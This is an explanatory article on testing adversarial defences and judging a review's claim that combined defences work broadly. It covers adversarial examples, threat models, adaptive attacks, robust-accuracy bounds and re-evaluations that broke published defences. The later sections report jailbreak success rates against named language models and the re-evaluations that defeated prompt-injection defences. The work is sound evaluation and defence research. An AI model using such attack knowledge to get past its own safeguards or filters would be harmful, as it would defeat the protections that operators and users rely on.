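# Judging a literature review's claim that combined adversarial defences are broadly effective

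## Attacks, defences and what a test of a defence can show

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of how to withstand them. An adversarial attack is an input deliberately chosen to make a model err or do what its operator forbids. A defence is any change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to make such attacks fail. The subject covers programs that label images, programs that detect harmful software, and the language models behind chatbots. Researchers have proposed many defences for all of these, and survey articles often report that a combined defence, meaning two or more defences in one system, works well in general. How far to believe such a report depends on what a test of a defence can show.

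### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a machine-learning model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces the early work on such attacks to spam filters, which researchers had learned to fool by 2004. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when two groups independently found a general way to fool neural networks. The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image classifier, GoogLeNet, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

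The pattern was anything but random. For every pixel value, the researchers worked out in which direction a small change would make the network more wrong (this direction is the sign of the gradient), and then moved the value by a fixed amount ε that way. In symbols:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, and J the cost, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. In the panda case ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the effect is large because many small changes add up. If an image has n values and the weights attached to them have average size m, the changes together can shift a network unit's input by about ε·m·n, although no single value has moved by more than ε. This shift is large when the image has enough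 pixels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a classifier can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on the altered panda image.

Attacks on other kinds of system alter the input in other ways. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that someone attacking a malware detector may care only about making a malicious program pass as benign, and that the change to the program need not be small as long as the program still does its harm. Attackers of language models write text. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model past the limits its operator has set. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the system acts against its user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats both as instances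 of the problem that image researchers had already been studying for a decade.

### What the attacker may do

Researchers can test a defence only against a specified kind of attack. An attacker who may replace the panda photograph with one of a gibbon, for example, will always get the label "gibbon", which shows nothing about the defence. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model an integral part of the defence and argue that, without one, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

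In image studies the central item is a limit on the change:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for some measure of how much the altered image differs from the original, and ε is now the attacker's budget. Under the most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any one pixel value. A typical budget is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256 (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*). The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance instead, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones within the same budget. Real attackers are not bound by such limits, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the bound because it is precise, and because a classifier that fails within it will almost certainly fail against freer attackers too. The bound also protects the defender from unfair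 tests. If a defence is claimed to hold up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, researchers can learn something about its usefulness from an attack that needs a distance of 2, but that attack does not refute the claim.

The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients as in the panda case. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just the final answer. In many studies, the attacker's access falls between these two.

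The assumption that an attacker knows how a defence works comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century because designs leak and people reverse-engineer them. A defender may still keep a small secret, but Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace it if it gets out and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet both conditions, but a single random offset added to every output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtraction. The assumption also has a practical benefit, because a defence that is robust to an attacker who knows everything is also robust to one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold.

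### Defences and their scores

Most published defences belong to one of a few families, and many combine several.

- Adversarial training trains the model on attacks that the developers generate afresh against it as training goes on, each with its correct label.
- Input transformation alters every input before the model receives it, for instance by removing noise from an image or paraphrasing a prompt.
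- Detection adds a test for suspicious inputs, so that the system can refuse to answer them.
- An ensemble puts the same input to several models and merges their answers, often by a vote.
- A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated bound changes the output. One such method, randomised smoothing, takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of the input.
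- Filters around a language model classify what the user sends, or what the model writes, and block what looks harmful. With a specially trained model between them they form layered safeguards.

Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training and randomised smoothing lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that formal proofs about a network require a great deal of computation when the network is large.

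The basic score for a classifier is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the percentage of images that the model labels correctly both unaltered and under every change within the bound. An image therefore counts as a failure if even one allowed change makes the model mislabel it.

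Studies of language models more often report an attack success rate, the share of the attacker's goals that the attacker achieved. This rate means little without the number of tries per goal and the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. It also needs to be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the defence wrongly blocks, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

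### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test. The simplest example is a stored list of prompts that once worked against some other model. A standard attack program on its default settings is also static, because although it computes new inputs for each model, nobody has adjusted it to this defence. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works.

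Suppose a defence cleans each image before classifying it. A static attack made for the bare classifier may fail because the cleaning step removes the attack's pattern. An adaptive attacker reads the description of the cleaning step and looks for a pattern that survives it. Carlini and colleagues hold that tests without adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility", since existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences and may fail on a new one for that reason alone. A defence can even hide the gradient that an attack program follows while the classifier still makes the same errors. Later, stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences in this field, so anyone reading a table of results needs to know whether the attacks were static or adaptive.

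### Why a failed attack proves so little

Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only one way past a defence to show that it can fail, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The defender cannot do this by trying every possible input. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 values. If the attacker can move each value by up to 8 steps either way, each has 17 options, which gives roughly 10 to the power 3,780 possible images. Random sampling does not help much either, because it easily misses rare failures and a capable attacker does not search at random. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion cases.

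So researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. For images, they usually use projected gradient descent, which repeats the panda step many times and pulls the image back to the edge of the budget whenever it goes outside. How many images the attack fools depends on how long it runs. Doldo and colleagues report that an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was typically fooled after three steps, while some images can take thousands. Researchers who stop at fifty steps record those images as robust. Stopping early is tempting because a thousand steps on each ImageNet test image takes as much computation as a hundred full passes of training.

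A successful attack proves a weakness, and anyone can check it by running the altered input through the model again. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed with these settings and this much effort. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) also points out that when an attack finds nothing within the bound, a stronger one still might. The robust accuracy that a study measures is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the same images.

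In a hypothetical example, a team tests a defended classifier on 1,000 images, of which it labels 900 correctly. A static attack changes the label on 200 of those, so the team publishes a robust accuracy of 70%. A year later, another team designs an adaptive attack that succeeds on 450 of the 900. Both attacks succeed on 150 of the same images, so together they break 200 + 450 − 150 = 500 images. A third team then proves, for 250 of the images, that no change within the bound can alter the label.

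| Evidence | Images still correct, of 1,000 | True robust accuracy on these images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | at most 90% |
| Static attack | 700 | at most 70% |
| Adaptive attack | 450 | at most 45% |
| Both attacks, counted image by image | 400 | at most 40% |
| Mathematical proof | 250 | at least 25% |

The published 70% is the correct share of images that survived the static attack (700), but it overestimates robust accuracy, which lies somewhere between 25% and 40%. Nobody knows whether the 150 images between those bounds are robust. The fourth row is lower than either attack's own row because an image counts only if it survives every attack. Further attacks can lower the upper bound but never raise it, and only a proof can raise the lower bound. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports results this way,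 with upper bounds from attacks and, for models that allow it, lower bounds from proofs.

For language models, the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the rate the best attacker within the threat model could achieve, provided that the judge labels answers correctly. A judge that labels a harmless answer as harmful makes the defence look worse than it is, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

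The attacks in a test are a workable substitute for the true worst case. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn that developers may improve a model against these attacks without improving it against the worst case. An early result from Goodfellow and colleagues needs this caution. After adversarial training, their classifier's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples of handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a large gain, but the model had trained on the same one-step attack, which, according to Carlini and colleagues, was never meant as a strong test. The result does not measure how the classifier would do against a more patient attacker.

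Failed attacks are still useful evidence. If capable people who know the design try hard to break it in several different ways and keep failing, it becomes reasonable to think that the ceiling is close to the true value. Only a proof would be stronger evidence. But the strength of the evidence from failed attacks depends on the effort behind them, which a percentage alone does not show.

### Kinds of review

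Anyone who reads a claim about defences in general is usually reading a review, and the word covers several quite different kinds of work.

In a narrative survey, the authors pick the studies they consider important, then explain and interpret them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* is close to this type. Vassilev and colleagues say they based it on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formulas for attack methods and compares their speed. Such works give a good overview of a field, but any general verdict in them rests on the authors' judgement about what to include and whom to believe.

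A systematic review is meant to let others check that judgement. The review team chooses the question, search terms and inclusion rules beforehand, reports how many studies it found and why it dropped some, and grades the quality of the rest. Another team could repeat the search and should arrive at much the same list of studies.

A meta-analysis then pools the numbers, usually as an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. This requires studies that measure the same thing, and robustness studies often do not. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve language-model defences, largely following each one's original procedure, and warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. Pooling also does not correct for weak attacks, because the average of several upper bounds on robustness is still only an upper bound.

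Surveys, systematic reviews and meta-analyses use other people's existing results. In a benchmark comparison, one team runs new experiments, testing many defences with the same attacks under the same threat model. RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to resist attack, does this with an ensemble of attacks, and Doldo and colleagues take their models from it. Using a common test removes many of the differences that make published figures hard to compare, but the test is still fixed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, conclude from attacking thirteen defences that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. For a defence with an unusual design, even a good benchmark may therefore give an upper bound on robustness that is well above the true value.

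## Restating the review's claim so that it can be tested

No experiment could contradict the claim that "combined defences are broadly effective", because it does not specify which defences it covers, which attacks they faced or how much protection counts as effective. A reader who wants to check it has to go back to the review behind it, and may find a narrower claim there.

### What published reviews report

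*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reviews defences for image classification and for object detection, in which a program must find the things in a picture as well as name them. It gives no search terms or rules for including a study. Each defence has a row in a table, with columns for the attacks covered, the datasets used and the "best performance". In the table for image changes too faint to notice, all 17 rows list the fast gradient sign method (the one-step attack from the panda example), and three list no other attack.

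The "best performance" is usually a single percentage and a dataset name. The tables do not show which of the listed attacks the percentage is for, how large a change the attacker could make, or how well an undefended model did. Three of the 17 rows have no number, only the remark that the defence rejects adversarial samples. In four rows, the best figure comes from a dataset that the row does not list as used. Picking the best figure also favours easy datasets. For PatchCleanser, which masks parts of an image to neutralise a hostile sticker, the table gives 97.5% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In their text, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that on the full 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser provably classifies 62.1% of images correctly when a square patch covers 2% of the pixels.

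They write that particular defences tend to resist particular attacks and that no single mechanism deals with all of them. They mention that some methods, such as cleaning an image by compressing and rebuilding it, can work alongside others, but they list ensembles that combine several models or techniques as a direction for future research.

In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2024 white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues map defences to the stages of a model's life, from collecting data to updating the finished system. They count 24 papers on adversarial machine learning in the cyber domain for 2014 and 5,415 for 2023. They took a large sample from Scopus, a database of academic publications, and assessed it with ASReview, a machine-learning tool for literature reviews. They say they did not verify how well the defences work in practice.

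Brink and colleagues write that adding more models creates a sort of layered defence. In their example, several models vote on the output, so an attack has to account for all of them. This is a sensible argument about what an attacker would have to do, but it is not a measurement of whether attackers can do it. They also warn that some defences look better on paper than in the real world, and name defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%, though they note a remaining weakness to black-box attacks. Brink and colleagues report that later work proved it less robust than its inventors had claimed. Readers could therefore form opposite opinions of distillation, depending on which review they read.

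*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sorts defences into eight categories, including "hybrid". This category shows that researchers build hybrid defences, but not that they work, and the abstract does not rank them above the other seven categories. The abstract lists poor generalisation, a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and difficulty in adapting as limitations of defences.

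Older reviews also had selection problems. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) wrote *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* to follow up a survey they had published three years earlier. More than 3,000 papers had appeared since then, and they chose mainly peer-reviewed work from prestigious venues and emphasised attacks. That is a reasonable way to give readers an outlook on a crowded field, but it cannot show how often a type of defence succeeds, because nobody knows how the omitted papers would have changed the count.

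A review can document how it selected papers and still end up with results that can't be compared. For *Strategies for protection against adversarial attacks in AI models*, Shayea, Zabil and colleagues followed PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. They found 1,988 records, removed 287 duplicates, excluded 1,073 papers based on title and abstract and another 577 after reading the full text, and kept 51. They describe ensembles as a way to increase robustness "because attacking an ensemble is not as easy as attacking a single model", but don't say there how much harder it is, or for which attacker. They also write that the lack of critical comparison between methods leaves readers unsure of their relative effectiveness, and call for an objective measure of how well a defence protects.

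Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) come closer to what a reader needs in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, which is separate from the NIST taxonomy with the same main title. They list their search terms, report 437 candidate sources, and record each paper's threat model, attack or defence type, data type and measure of success, and whether its evaluation took detection into account. They converted attack budgets and measures to a common form where they could. Footnotes mark where papers in the same table use different measures.

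These reviews offer categories, individual results and plausible reasons why combining defences might help. The claim that combinations generally do help needs further evidence, and its wording determines what that evidence would have to cover.

### What "combined" has to name

A claim about a combined defence has to specify what is combined, because the term covers very different systems. Shayea and colleagues describe a malware study in which researchers built ten neural-network detectors, one trained without any attacks and nine trained with one adversarial method each. They then trained an eleventh on a mixture of attacks, and it performed best. The eleventh detector is a single model trained on varied attacks, so its result does not show that other combinations would work, such as a vote among the first ten detectors or a filter placed in front of a detector.

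The rule that joins the components matters as much as the list. Suppose that an operator puts two filters in front of a chatbot, and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests. If the system blocks whatever either filter flags, an attacker has to get past both, and harmless users lose between 2% and 4% of their requests, depending on how far the two sets of mistakes overlap. If the system blocks only what both filters flag, harmless users lose at most 2%, but the attacker needs to fool only one filter. The components are identical in the two systems, yet adding the second filter makes the first system stricter and the second more lenient. (Whether one attack can fool both filters at once is a question for tests of particular combinations.)

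Order can matter too, since a cleaning step placed before a detector may remove the traces that the detector looks for.

A complete description of a defence can be short. DetectorGuard, one of the systems that Chattopadhyay and colleagues cover, protects against patches that make an object detector miss an object. An ordinary detector draws boxes around the objects it finds, and a second, more robust component estimates whether there is an object at each place in the image. If the boxes account for everything the second component found, the system returns the ordinary detector's output. Otherwise, it raises an alert. This description is enough for an attacker, or a researcher acting as one, to work out what an attack would have to achieve.

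### What "effective" has to name

Fooling rate and robust accuracy sound alike but can give different numbers for the same experiment. Akhtar and colleagues define the fooling rate as the percentage of adversarial images on which the model's prediction is wrong. The hypothetical classifier from the previous section labelled 900 of 1,000 images correctly until an adaptive attack changed 450 of those labels. If the researchers attacked only those 900 images, the fooling rate is 50%. The robust accuracy is 45%, because its total also includes the 100 images that the classifier got wrong from the start.

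Detectors make this worse because they let a system refuse an input as well as label it correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a system labels 40 of 100 attacked images correctly, refuses 50 and gets 10 wrong. Its accuracy is 40% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. Either rule may be fair, depending on what the system is used for. A mail server can set aside a suspicious attachment with little harm, but a car that refuses to interpret a stop sign may not stop. A reader who sees "90%" therefore needs to know how refusals were counted.

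The baseline is the figure against which an improvement is measured. In another invented example, an undefended classifier has a robust accuracy of 5%, adversarial training alone brings it to 48%, an input filter alone to 20%, and the two together to 50%. A paper could truthfully report that the combination raises robust accuracy tenfold, but adding the filter to an adversarially trained model gains only two percentage points, which may be noise in a small test. A claim about combining defences should therefore compare the combination with its best single component, not with the undefended model, and both should face equally determined attackers.

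The claim also has to include the number of tries the attacker gets. If each try against a chatbot has a 5% chance of success and tries are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The same safeguard could therefore be reported as having a 5% or a 92% attack success rate, depending on the number of tries. Real tries are seldom fully independent, so the true figure for 50 tries could be well below 92%.

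An effective defence can also make a system worse in harmless use, through lower clean accuracy, more false positives or slower answers. Brink and colleagues point out that added models must run fast enough not to overburden the system. A defence that barely affects harmless use may still offer weak protection. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that DetectorGuard lowers performance on clean images by less than 1%, and the best performance they list for it is 32%, on the KITTI dataset. Both figures are needed to judge the defence.

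### What "broadly" has to name

"Broadly effective" implies that the defences work across a range of at least four things: attacks, data, models and tasks. A defence tested against eight attacks, but only on handwritten digits, has been tested on many attacks but little variety of data. If a defence protected six classifiers that all share one design, the range of models could be narrow, which is easy to miss because six models look like a lot.

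"Broadly" is also ambiguous about quantity. It could mean that every combination tested was effective, that most were, or that they were effective on average. One well-run test within the stated range in which a combination fails would refute the first reading, but not the other two. Testing the second requires counting all the combinations tested, including those that failed, and testing the third requires results on a common scale. How to weigh the studies is a separate problem, but we can't start on it until we know which reading is meant.

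### A template, and one claim put into it

The pieces fit into one long sentence:

> On [task and data], [model] protected by [components], combined by [rule], achieves [measure and value] against [attacks], compared with [value] for [baseline]. The attacker knows [knowledge] and is limited to [budget]. The defence degrades harmless use by [amount].

Each bracket in the restated claim stands for something that could change the conclusion. MagNet is a useful test case because it combines two kinds of defence. One or more detector networks learn what normal inputs look like, and a reformer network pushes altered inputs back towards the normal range. The table fills in the brackets for MagNet, using the survey of vision defences.

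| Part of the sentence | What Chattopadhyay and colleagues give for MagNet |
|---|---|
| Task and data | Image classification on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
| Model | A neural-network classifier, left unaltered |
| Components | One or more detectors and a reformer |
| Rule for joining them | Not given |
| Measure and value | 94% on MNIST, with no statement of what the percentage measures |
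| Attacks | The fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool |
| Attacker's knowledge | Black-box, or "gray-box", meaning partial knowledge |
| Budget | Small changes, with no limit stated |
| Baseline | Not given |
| Cost to harmless use | A low false positive rate, with no figure |

The original MagNet paper may fill all of these gaps, since a survey of dozens of methods has to leave things out. But a reader who has only the survey does not yet have a claim to test. A testable version would be roughly this: if a grey-box attacker alters MNIST digits with any of the four listed methods, within a limit ε, a classifier with MagNet's detectors and reformer correctly labels or rejects at least 94% of the attacked images, compared with B% for the reformer alone. It also rejects at most F% of unaltered digits. The letters stand for numbers to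 look up in the original paper. "Correctly labels or rejects" is a guess at the measure, which the reader would also have to check there.

The restated claim is false if a grey-box attacker gets 10% of the digits past MagNet within ε. The same success by a white-box attacker would not refute the claim, which doesn't cover such attackers, but it would matter to anyone planning to rely on MagNet. Even if the restated claim is true, it is not broad, because it covers only handwritten digits and four attack methods.

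### Worst case per input, average per attack

Even a claim with every bracket filled can mislead if it incorrectly combines the results of several attacks into one figure. Suppose a classifier labels ten inputs correctly before any attack, and each of three attacks makes it mislabel a different three.

| Attack | Inputs it breaks | Inputs still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 70% |
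| B | 4, 5, 6 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 70% |
| Average of A, B and C | | | 70% |
| Whichever of A, B and C works | 1 to 9 | 1 | 10% |

Each of the three attacks alone leaves 70% accuracy, so the average is also 70%. An attacker who can use all three breaks 90% of inputs, leaving 10% accuracy.

In symbols, let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the classifier still gets input i right under attack j, and 0 if it does not. With n inputs and k attacks,

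average accuracy = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

The second formula takes the minimum inside the sum over inputs, so it uses the most damaging attack for each input separately. Using the single most successful attack for the whole set is not enough, because in the example each attack alone leaves accuracy at 70%.

A reader cannot work out the worst-case accuracy from a table of separate percentages either. If attacks A, B and C had all broken the same three inputs, the table would still show 70% three times, and the worst-case accuracy would be 70%. When each of k attacks breaks a share b of the inputs, the worst-case accuracy lies between 1 − kb (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − b. Here, that range is 10% to 70%. To narrow it, the reader needs a record of which attacks broke which inputs.

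The worst case usually describes an attacker better than the average does. Someone with a copy of the classifier can run all three attacks privately and send only the input that works. Someone attacking a chatbot can try one method after another until the operator notices. The average describes someone who picks one method without regard to the target and then gives up. Such people exist, and an operator may want to know how many of them a filter stops, but it is odd to base a claim of robustness on the assumption that attackers behave this way.

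Another weakness of averages is that they depend on which attacks the researchers happened to include. If three attacks that have no effect were added to the example, the average accuracy would rise from 70% to 85%, even though the classifier and its worst-case accuracy would be unchanged.

### Why breadth has to be shown

This matters because there are good reasons to doubt that a defence that stops one attack will tend to stop the others. For images, some of those reasons come from simple geometry.

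In the earlier example of a small colour picture with 3,072 values, the typical ℓ∞ limit is 0.031. If an attacker changes every value by that amount, the straight-line length of the change is 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7, which is more than three times an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But the ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. The two sets of permitted changes overlap, and neither contains the other. A perfect defence against one set could therefore fail against changes that are only in the other. Some protection may well carry over, but a test under one limit does not measure how much.

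Many attacks do not fit such limits. Akhtar and colleagues note that the usual formula, a small addition to a natural image, leaves out visible patches and attacks that replace the whole image with a synthetic one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list classification defences against faint changes and against patches in separate tables, and no defence appears in both. The tables therefore give no basis for assuming that a defence against one kind of attack would work against the other, though they do not prove that it would fail.

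Where researchers have tested defences against the next attack, the defences have often failed. Early defences against patches found and removed noisy regions of an image. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, attackers then made patches with natural-looking patterns, which got past those defences. So a result for "patches" may hold only for noisy patches.

Adversarial training has a similar history. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe how large models trained on attacks from fast one-step methods learned to make those methods produce weak attacks, but did not become properly resistant to strong ones. The models remained vulnerable to attacks made on other, undefended models, and to a new one-step attack that begins with a small random move. Researchers then added attacks made on several other models to the training data, a method called ensemble adversarial training. This improved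 resistance to black-box attacks on ImageNet, until more advanced black-box attacks lowered the accuracy again. The broader training helped, but results tables from the time could not have shown how much it would help against later attacks.

The problem also occurs outside image classification. Tekeste and colleagues discuss a study of smart grids by Bondok and colleagues, in which a shared model forecasts electricity use from data held by many participants. Adversarial training was an acceptable defence against sophisticated attacks designed for this setting, but it did not always generalise to new ones. One new attack made changes that looked statistically normal for power consumption but still caused large forecasting errors. For image classifiers, *A Review on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Image Classification Models* states that existing defences often fail against adaptive or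 unseen attacks.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how uneven a language model's resistance to attacks can be. It used AI agents to turn published jailbreak papers into working code, then ran 30 attacks against ten models with the same harmful requests (AdvBench) and the same judge (GPT-4o). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant on average, with a mean attack success rate of 9.13%. Half of the attacks never succeeded against it, but Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and RTS 51.1%. Both of these attacks disguise the harmful request.

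The mean success rate of 9.13% is a poor measure of how often a capable attacker would succeed. Mousetrap and RTS account for nearly half of the sum of the 30 success rates, and the other 28 attacks average about 5%. Leaving those two out would have made the model look almost twice as safe. Adding 30 more attacks that never work would have brought the mean below 5%, with Mousetrap still at 82%. If every attack ran on the same requests, an attacker free to choose among the 30 would have succeeded on at least 82% of those requests, since Mousetrap alone achieves that.

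GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, shows the same pattern with a higher mean attack success rate, 29.5%. Six attacks never succeeded, while one, JailCon-CIT, succeeded 94% of the time. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, every attack succeeded at least half the time. An average can therefore reflect general weakness in one model and severe vulnerability to a few attacks in another, and these problems would need different remedies.

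These figures come from only one set of requests and one automated judge, and both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1 date from 2025. The attacks are reconstructions, eight of them made from the text of a paper without the original code. When Fang and colleagues compared their versions with the published results, the success rates differed by 5.7 percentage points on average, in either direction. An error of that size could change the ranking of similar models, but it is small compared with the gap between 9% and 82%. The experiment compared models without varying the safeguards around them, so it does not show whether layered safeguards help. It does show that a model can have a low average attack success rate across many attacks and still fail almost completely against one of them.

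Results also carried over poorly between models. JailCon-CIT succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1, 0% on GPT-OSS-120B and 100% on Qwen3-14B. The best type of attack also depended on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that refine a prompt using the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that draw many candidate prompts and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, the refining attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the others. A researcher who tested a safeguard only on GPT-4, using the type of attack that worked best there, would have chosen the less effective type for GPT-5.1.

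## Checking whether the reviewed defences survived later attacks

When a review restates a claim about a defence, the figures usually come from the people who invented it. For many defences, other researchers have since tried stronger attacks and published lower figures, sometimes years before the review repeats the old ones. For example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues list MagNet at 94% on handwritten digits in their 2025 survey, although Carlini and Wagner had published *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" Are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* in 2017.

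### From a table row to a re-evaluation

A re-evaluation is a later test of a published defence, usually by other people and with stronger attacks. To find one, a reader starts with the original paper that the review cites. That paper should contain the figure the review reports, along with details the review left out, such as the attacker's budget and knowledge. If the figure isn't there, or belongs to another dataset, the review's entry is wrong, and there is no point in checking whether the reported result survived later attacks.

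The next step is to use an academic search engine to list later papers that cite the original. Most will mention the defence only in passing, so it helps to search them for words like "circumvent", "bypass" and "adaptive". For MagNet, it is quicker to check the reference list of Athalye and colleagues, which includes Carlini and Wagner's paper. That paper's title states its conclusion, but the reader still has to open it to check that the attack needed no more knowledge than MagNet's claim allows.

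Many re-evaluations are harder to find because researchers test defences in batches. The title *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* names none of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, although each has its own section in the paper. It therefore helps to search the text of large re-evaluations for the names of the defence and its inventors.

RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers, is another place to look, but a defence's absence from it is not a bad sign in itself. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) states that RobustBench excludes models that give an attacker no gradient, use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying. Standard attacks cannot reliably measure these models' robustness.

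A reader who finds a re-evaluation should check that it tested the same defence under the same conditions. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits that each defence's inventors had set, so their results apply directly to the original claims. But even careful re-evaluations involve some substitutions. PixelDefend cleans images with a generative model, and Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of that model because a trained copy was available. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 46% to 9%, too large a drop for the substitution to explain. Croce and colleagues tested another defence on batches of 50 images, where its inventors had used 512. Its accuracy fell by about five points, and the batch size might account for some of that.

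Such doubts are smaller when the attackers can run the inventors' own code. Only four of the nine defences in the 2018 study had complete public code at the time. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they studied. They also wrote to the inventors before publishing, and all but one team, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. Inventors sometimes repair a defence after a successful attack. The old attack then provides little evidence about the new version, which has to be tested with a new adaptive attack.

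If the search finds nothing, the reader has learned very little. Perhaps nobody has tried to break the defence, or someone tried, failed and had nothing to publish. The accurate label for such a defence is "not re-tested", rather than "broken" or "robust".

### Six re-evaluations, 2017 to 2025

Six studies make up most of the record. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues (2018), Tramèr and colleagues (2020) and Croce and colleagues (2022) followed, all working mainly on image classifiers. The other two studies, both from 2025, covered language models. Zhan, Fang and colleagues published *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, and Nasr and colleagues followed later that year with a paper that also appears at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference.

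The percentages in the table are robust accuracy for image defences (higher is better for the defender) and attack success rates for language-model defences (lower is better).

| Study | Defences tested | How chosen | Original result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | 10 | Published methods for detecting adversarial examples | Presented as able to detect attacks | All 10 bypassed |
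| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | Defences at one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 46% for PixelDefend, over 60% for the best input transformations | 6 fell completely and 1 partly; 2 claims held |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | Papers from three leading conferences, one for each idea | Nearly all had passed adaptive tests by their inventors | All 13 lost accuracy, most of them falling to the level of a baseline model |
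| Croce and colleagues | 9 | A varied set of recent test-time defences | 34.5% to 79.2% | 3.7% to 66.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 8 | A "representative and practical subset" of prompt-injection defences | As low as 12% on one agent, under 9% on the other | Above 50% for every defence |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | Well-known defences covering a wide range of techniques | 0% to 62% | 71% to 100% |

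### Image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues took their nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they hid or distorted the gradient that attack programs follow. According to the abstract, the attacks circumvented six of these seven completely and one partially, though the result may be quoted less exactly as "seven of nine broken".

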